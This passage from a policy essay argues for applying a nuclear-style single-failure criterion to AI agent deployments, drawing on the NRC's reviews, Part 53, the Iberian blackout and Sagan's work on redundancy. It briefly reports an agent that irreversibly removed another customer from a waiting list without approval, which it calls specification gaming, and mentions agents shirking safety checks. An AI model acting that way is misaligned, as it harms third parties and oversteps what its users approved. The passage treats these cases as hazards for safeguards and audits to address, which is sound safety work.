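Nuclear experience offers some support. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that advises the NRC, reviewed the criterion in its June 2005 *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"*. It found that searching for the most limiting single failure leads to a systematic study of a design's weaknesses and has generally produced robust designs. Much of that benefit comes from the search, because once somebody has noticed that one file controls two safeguards in an agent system, splitting the file takes little work.

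The analyst still has to judge likelihood when choosing which failures to list, so the criterion leaves people arguing about the list instead of estimated probabilities. That is an improvement because an outsider can challenge a list more easily. An auditor who suspects that a failure is missing from the list can name it and ask what would happen, but one who suspects that a stated miss rate is too low may need thousands of tests to prove it.

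### The American review

Critics of the criterion think requirements should be based on risk. Suppose that in one deployment the failure of a single part could lose the database, but this happens only once in 100,000 years. Another deployment has two independent safeguards that each miss 1 in 100 destructive commands, and its agent proposes one such command a day. The first deployment fails the criterion and the second passes, even though the second loses its database about once every 27 years, more than 3,600 times as often as the first.

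The advisory committee found the same problem in reactors. NRC staff had used computer models of plants to see how redundancy in different systems affected the estimated frequency of core damage. The effects differed by two orders of magnitude. Removing redundancy greatly raised the estimate for some systems and barely changed it for others. The committee concluded that the criterion could impose a burden with little benefit and could focus attention on very rare accidents. The criterion had also failed to ensure adequate reliability against common-cause failures, multiple independent failures, failures of support systems and repeated human error, so the NRC had added rules such as the one on station blackout.

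In August 2005 the staff sent the NRC's commissioners NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Alternatives to the Single-Failure Criterion* (2005), with four options.

| Option | What would change |
|---|---|
| Keep the criterion | The NRC would go on adjusting it when a particular licensing issue arose |
| Use frequencies to choose the accidents | Designers could leave out sufficiently rare sequences, including the assumed single failure, but might have to add likelier ones |
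| Rank equipment by its importance to safety | Less important safety equipment would need less redundancy |
| Set reliability targets | Frequent events would call for more redundancy and diversity, and rare ones for less |

The staff did not choose among the options, and the advisory committee agreed that it was too early to choose. The commissioners made the question part of a wider plan for new reactor rules, and NRC's *Approaches to Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2006) asked the public which option it preferred.

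*Staff Recommendations Regarding a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Revision* (Reyes, 2007) reports comments on the plan from ten organisations and individuals. Nine wanted the NRC to drop the criterion or tie it to risk, and some called it an arbitrary redundancy requirement. The tenth wanted to keep it until standards committees had revised their codes. Their near-unanimous view is weak evidence about safety, because most of the commenters were reactor builders, industry groups and engineering societies. Reyes recommended postponing the new rules until an advanced reactor project needed them, and the commissioners agreed in September 2007.

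The new rules, Part 53, appeared in March 2026 as an optional route to a licence. They rely much more on risk assessment and omit the single-failure criterion, which remains in the older rules. But for most of the events it covers, a safety analysis under Part 53 still may not rely exclusively on a single engineered feature, human action or administrative control, "no matter how robust" (eCFR, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, 2026).

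People objected to this clause from both sides. In its reply to public comments, NRC (2026) describes one commenter who called it a remnant of the single-failure criterion and two who wanted it deleted. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, wanted it to also cover the accidents that designers use to set requirements for the most important safety equipment. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, asked for the full criterion as an option. The NRC refused all these requests. It said the clause is more flexible than the criterion because a designer can provide defence in depth by other means, without accommodating every single failure. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, which favours rules based fully on risk and performance, calls the result a hybrid.

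So after two decades of review, a regulator with detailed risk models and long operating records for its reactors still does not accept a safety argument that depends on one safeguard. An AI regulator has far less data, so the case for such a clause is stronger. In the example above, nobody could establish that the single part fails only once in 100,000 years. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 300,000 deployments running for a year without that failure. The critics have a stronger argument about the pair of safeguards, because a developer can measure how often both miss the same command. A regulator could therefore require the criterion and also limit the measured joint miss rate, as aviation rules combine a single-failure requirement with a probability limit.

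Numerical limits are also hard to enforce. The advisory committee noted that regulators would need a way to define noncompliance with a reliability target. If a judge is allowed to miss at most 1 in 100 harmful commands and misses 3 of 100 in a monthly test, the company may have broken the rule or been unlucky, because a judge exactly at the limit would miss 3 or more about 8% of the time.

### Accidents in which every part works

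A deeper objection from Nancy Leveson and other systems theorists is that many accidents come from the way working parts interact, so a rule about failed parts directs attention to the wrong place. One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that sensors in the landing legs gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, as engineers knew they might. The software stored the signal, treated it as a touchdown and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors behaved as expected and the software met its written requirements, so a second identical set of both would have done the same.

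Agents can cause harm in this way too. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an incident in August in which an AI agent removed another customer from a waiting list. This achieved what the user had asked for, but the user had not explicitly approved the method and the agent could not reverse it. The agency classes this as "specification gaming", in which an agent finds a shortcut that meets the stated goal but conflicts with what the user meant. If the system allowed any customer's agent to change other customers' places, an analyst might find no broken component.

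The criterion covers such cases, as it covers the Monday accident with the deleted backups, but an inspector checking a table of failed components would find no row for them. A rule would therefore also have to require a hazard analysis such as STPA, and an auditor would have to judge how thoroughly the developer had done it. Leveson's objection is a good reason to reject a completed failure table as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to drop the table, since an inspector using it would find real faults such as the compromised credentials and wrong settings in earlier examples.

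The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut power to almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, shows how interactions can defeat a single-failure rule. Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's grid, reported that voltages had been within limits shortly beforehand and that the events went well beyond what the N-1 rule covers. It has an interest in that conclusion, because the Spanish government's inquiry criticised the company's planning of voltage control as well as the performance of power stations.

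As the voltage rose, generators disconnected to avoid damage, some at the correct voltage, as designed, and others too soon. Their loss pushed the voltage higher, which made more generators disconnect, and the grid collapsed within about half a minute.

If the operator was right, the grid passed its N-1 calculation and still collapsed. But a single-failure analysis should count everything that follows from the first loss. If the first disconnection caused the rest, the grid did not meet the criterion, whatever the calculation showed. If the rising voltage caused them all, it was a common cause that belonged on the list. Either way, the result depends on how well the analyst models each part's response. An AI deployment could collapse similarly if several agents, each following its instructions, resend their requests when a monitor is slow and slow it further.

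### Withholding permissions instead

Some security experts would avoid most of this analysis by never giving an agent a dangerous permission. The six agencies lean this way. According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, they advise against giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and recommend ideally using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

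This position has a lot in its favour. An agent that lacks a permission, as in the database redesign, doesn't gain it through clever wording or a model update, and the developer doesn't have to estimate how often several safeguards fail together. The agencies think such estimates will get harder as agents gain authority. ASIS International's *Agentic AI Safety Guidance* quotes their conclusion that the combined risks become "increasingly difficult to predict, observe, and contain".

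But if the work needs doing, some person or program must have the permission. The redesigned database deployment moved the power to delete permanently from the agent to a separate job, which can also fail. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. An agent that may read customer records and send email can leak the records, though neither permission alone would let it. And a withheld permission can return by accident, as internet access did in the Anthropic incidents.

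Withholding permissions is therefore one way to meet the criterion, not a replacement for it. If an agent has no route to the unacceptable outcome, even after any other single failure, the deployment passes with very little analysis. If the job needs a dangerous permission, the operator can use the criterion to work out what else has to be in place first. This would suit the gradual approach in the guidance, which A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* summarises as starting with lower-risk tasks and expanding an agent's autonomy only as the organisation's security controls mature. "Mature" is vague, and requiring the deployment to pass a single-failure test before each new permission would give it a definite meaning.

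### When a second safeguard makes things worse

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, argued that adding guards to nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, and each applies to AI.

An added component can itself cause the disaster. Each extra guard is another person who might turn on the site, as two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards did when they killed her in 1984, while she was prime minister of India. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, a metal plate that designers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. A company that buys five monitoring products and gives each one an administrator password has added five ways to lose its database. If each product has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least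 one is compromised that year is about 0.5%.

People may also work less carefully when they know that others are checking, which Sagan called social shirking. The agents that left safety problems to their teammates behaved similarly. Finally, extra protection can encourage people to take more risk. Suppose a second judge cuts the rate of missed commands from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500, and the company feels safe enough to let its agents do ten times as much work. If the agents used to propose one destructive command a day, they now propose ten, and the company loses its database every 50 days on average instead of every 100.

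A well-written criterion deals with the first of these dangers, because every safeguard goes on the component list and the analyst assumes that it can be compromised. Each of the five administrator passwords would then produce a cut set of size one. The criterion doesn't deal with the other two dangers, because the analyst assumes that the remaining safeguards work, however carelessly people check, and doesn't consider the number of commands. To address careless checking, a regulator would have to require tests of the safeguards working together, with checkers who know that the other safeguards are there. It could also require a new review when an agent's workload grows beyond a set multiple of what the company tested.

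Sagan's argument is a strong objection to a rule that only requires duplicate safeguards. Companies would comply in the cheapest way, by adding a second copy of the same judge, and would then trust it. A criterion about outcomes avoids this because it lets the developer remove a permission instead of adding a guard.

### Which deployments to cover

A regulator could define the scope by model size, by industry or by what the deployment can do. Model size is easy to check but a poor guide to risk, since a small model with an administrator password can delete a database just as a large one can. An industry list, like the EU's, is familiar to lawyers but misses dangerous deployments in ordinary companies and includes harmless ones in sensitive industries.

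It is better to base the requirement on what the agents are permitted to do and what could result. A reasonable test is whether the deployment could, by any route, cause severe and irreversible harm to people who have not agreed to bear it. A shop that loses its own sales records suffers most of the damage itself, so it already has a reason to protect them. If a hospital loses medication records, the harm can fall on patients, who have no say in how the hospital's agents work.

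| Deployment | Would the rule apply? |
|---|---|
| An assistant that drafts letters for a person to send | No |
| An agent with control of a shop's own sales records | Probably not |
| An agent that can change medication orders in a hospital | Yes |
| An agent that can switch equipment on a power grid | Yes |
| A test that asks a model to attack computers | Yes, because one open network can expose outsiders |

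The regulator would also have to decide whether an agent's mistake counts as the single failure or as the initiating event, which could be the most important choice in the rule. For the covered deployments, it should treat the mistake as the initiating event, because agents make mistakes too often for one remaining safeguard to be enough.

The requirement also needs a limit on the attacks it covers. American reactor owners do not have to design against attacks by an enemy of the United States, and Part 53 keeps that exclusion. Likewise, a hospital can't be expected to resist every operation by a foreign intelligence service that takes over several systems at once. The criterion provides a natural limit. It would require the hospital to survive an attacker of any skill who controls any one component or common-cause group, but not one who controls two unrelated components or groups.

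### Who audits the component list

Under the EU AI Act, developers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Self-assessment would be a weak way to enforce a single-failure rule, because developers gain by leaving shared causes of failure off the list. Private auditors would be more independent, but a developer who chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. A regulator could reduce that problem by assigning the auditor and charging the developer a fixed fee. Government inspectors would be the most independent, though few governments employ enough people who understand agent software.

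Whoever does the work needs the authority to add rows to the list and read access to the system's actual permissions, since a diagram may be out of date. They also need information from vendors, because public documents often don't show which components two products share. The rule would have to require vendors to disclose the base model, the hosting company and any shared login or proxy, at least to the auditor.

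Experts will still disagree about how to apply the criterion. In *Application of the Single Failure Criterion* (Doane, 2019), the NRC's senior manager asked the commissioners how it applied to one kind of valve in the emergency cooling system of NuScale's small reactor. The staff could not continue that technical review without an answer. Later that year the commissioners told them to review the design without assuming that the valve would fail to close, and to be flexible with the criterion where strict application was unnecessary for adequate protection. A specialist regulator with decades of practice needed its top officials to settle a question about one kind of valve, so an AI regulator should expect many such disputes. It would need a quick way to decide them and should publish the decisions, so that later developers don't have to argue the same points again.

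### What exemptions to allow

A rule with no exemptions would forbid some useful deployments whose risk is small, but the rule would have little effect if exemptions were easy to get. Part 53 offers a model, under which the NRC may exempt a plant from a requirement only if the exemption is lawful, is consistent with national security and creates no undue risk to the public. There must also be special circumstances. These include cases where the requirement would not serve its purpose, where complying would cost much more than the NRC expected when it adopted the requirement, or where the owner needs temporary relief and has tried in good faith to comply.

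For AI systems, the most common need would be temporary relief, such as during a database move. A regulator could grant it on the terms suggested earlier, a time limit and a rehearsed rollback. Permanent exemptions deserve more suspicion. A developer who asks for one because a failure is extremely unlikely should have to show where that estimate comes from. Years of records might be enough for ordinary hardware, but a claim about how a language model will behave should rarely be enough.

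The regulator could also offer a second route to approval, as the NRC now does. A developer with enough operating data could show directly that the chance of an unacceptable outcome is below a fixed limit, as long as the argument doesn't depend on any single safeguard. Few AI developers could use that route today, but it would give developers a reason to collect failure data and share it with the regulator.

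### What it would cost smaller developers

The analysis costs about the same for a small company as for a large one with a similar deployment, so it takes a larger share of the small company's revenue. Suppose listing the components, working out the cut sets and running the planned faults takes 20 working days at $800 a day, or $16,000. That is more than 5% of the yearly revenue of a company that earns $300,000, and about 0.005% for one that earns $300 million. Changes to the model or the permissions would add work each year. A second account, locked backups and a separate administrator would cost extra, and a two-person company may not have a second administrator.

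The simplest way to reduce the burden of the requirement is to keep its scope narrow. A small developer whose agent cannot cause any of the listed outcomes would need to show only that, which might take a day. This would also reward developers for withholding permissions, which is usually the cheapest way to make an agent safe.

A regulator could approve standard designs for those that do need dangerous permissions. Part 53 defines a standard design as one that owners can use for many reactors or sites without reopening or repeating the review. A cloud provider could submit a design with locked backups, separate logins and a gate that stays closed when its monitor sends no signal. A small developer who used it unchanged would have to analyse only its own additions. The provider would spread the cost of the review over thousands of customers, but a flaw in the approved design could expose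 all of them at once. The regulator would therefore want more than one such design on the market and a way to tell every user quickly about any fault found.

Large AI companies might welcome an expensive rule that keeps out competitors, and small ones might exaggerate its cost to avoid it. A trial would give the regulator better figures than either group would. During the American review, commenters asked the NRC to test draft requirements on a real reactor before making them law, and *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2007) records the commissioners' instruction to test the underlying approach on an actual design. An AI regulator could recruit perhaps twenty operators of hospital, utility and similar systems, and have auditors apply the criterion to their systems and count the single points of failure the operators had missed. It could then compare the cost of finding and fixing these with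 the harm they might have caused. If the auditors found very few, the regulator would have good reason to leave the criterion as guidance for all but the most dangerous deployments.
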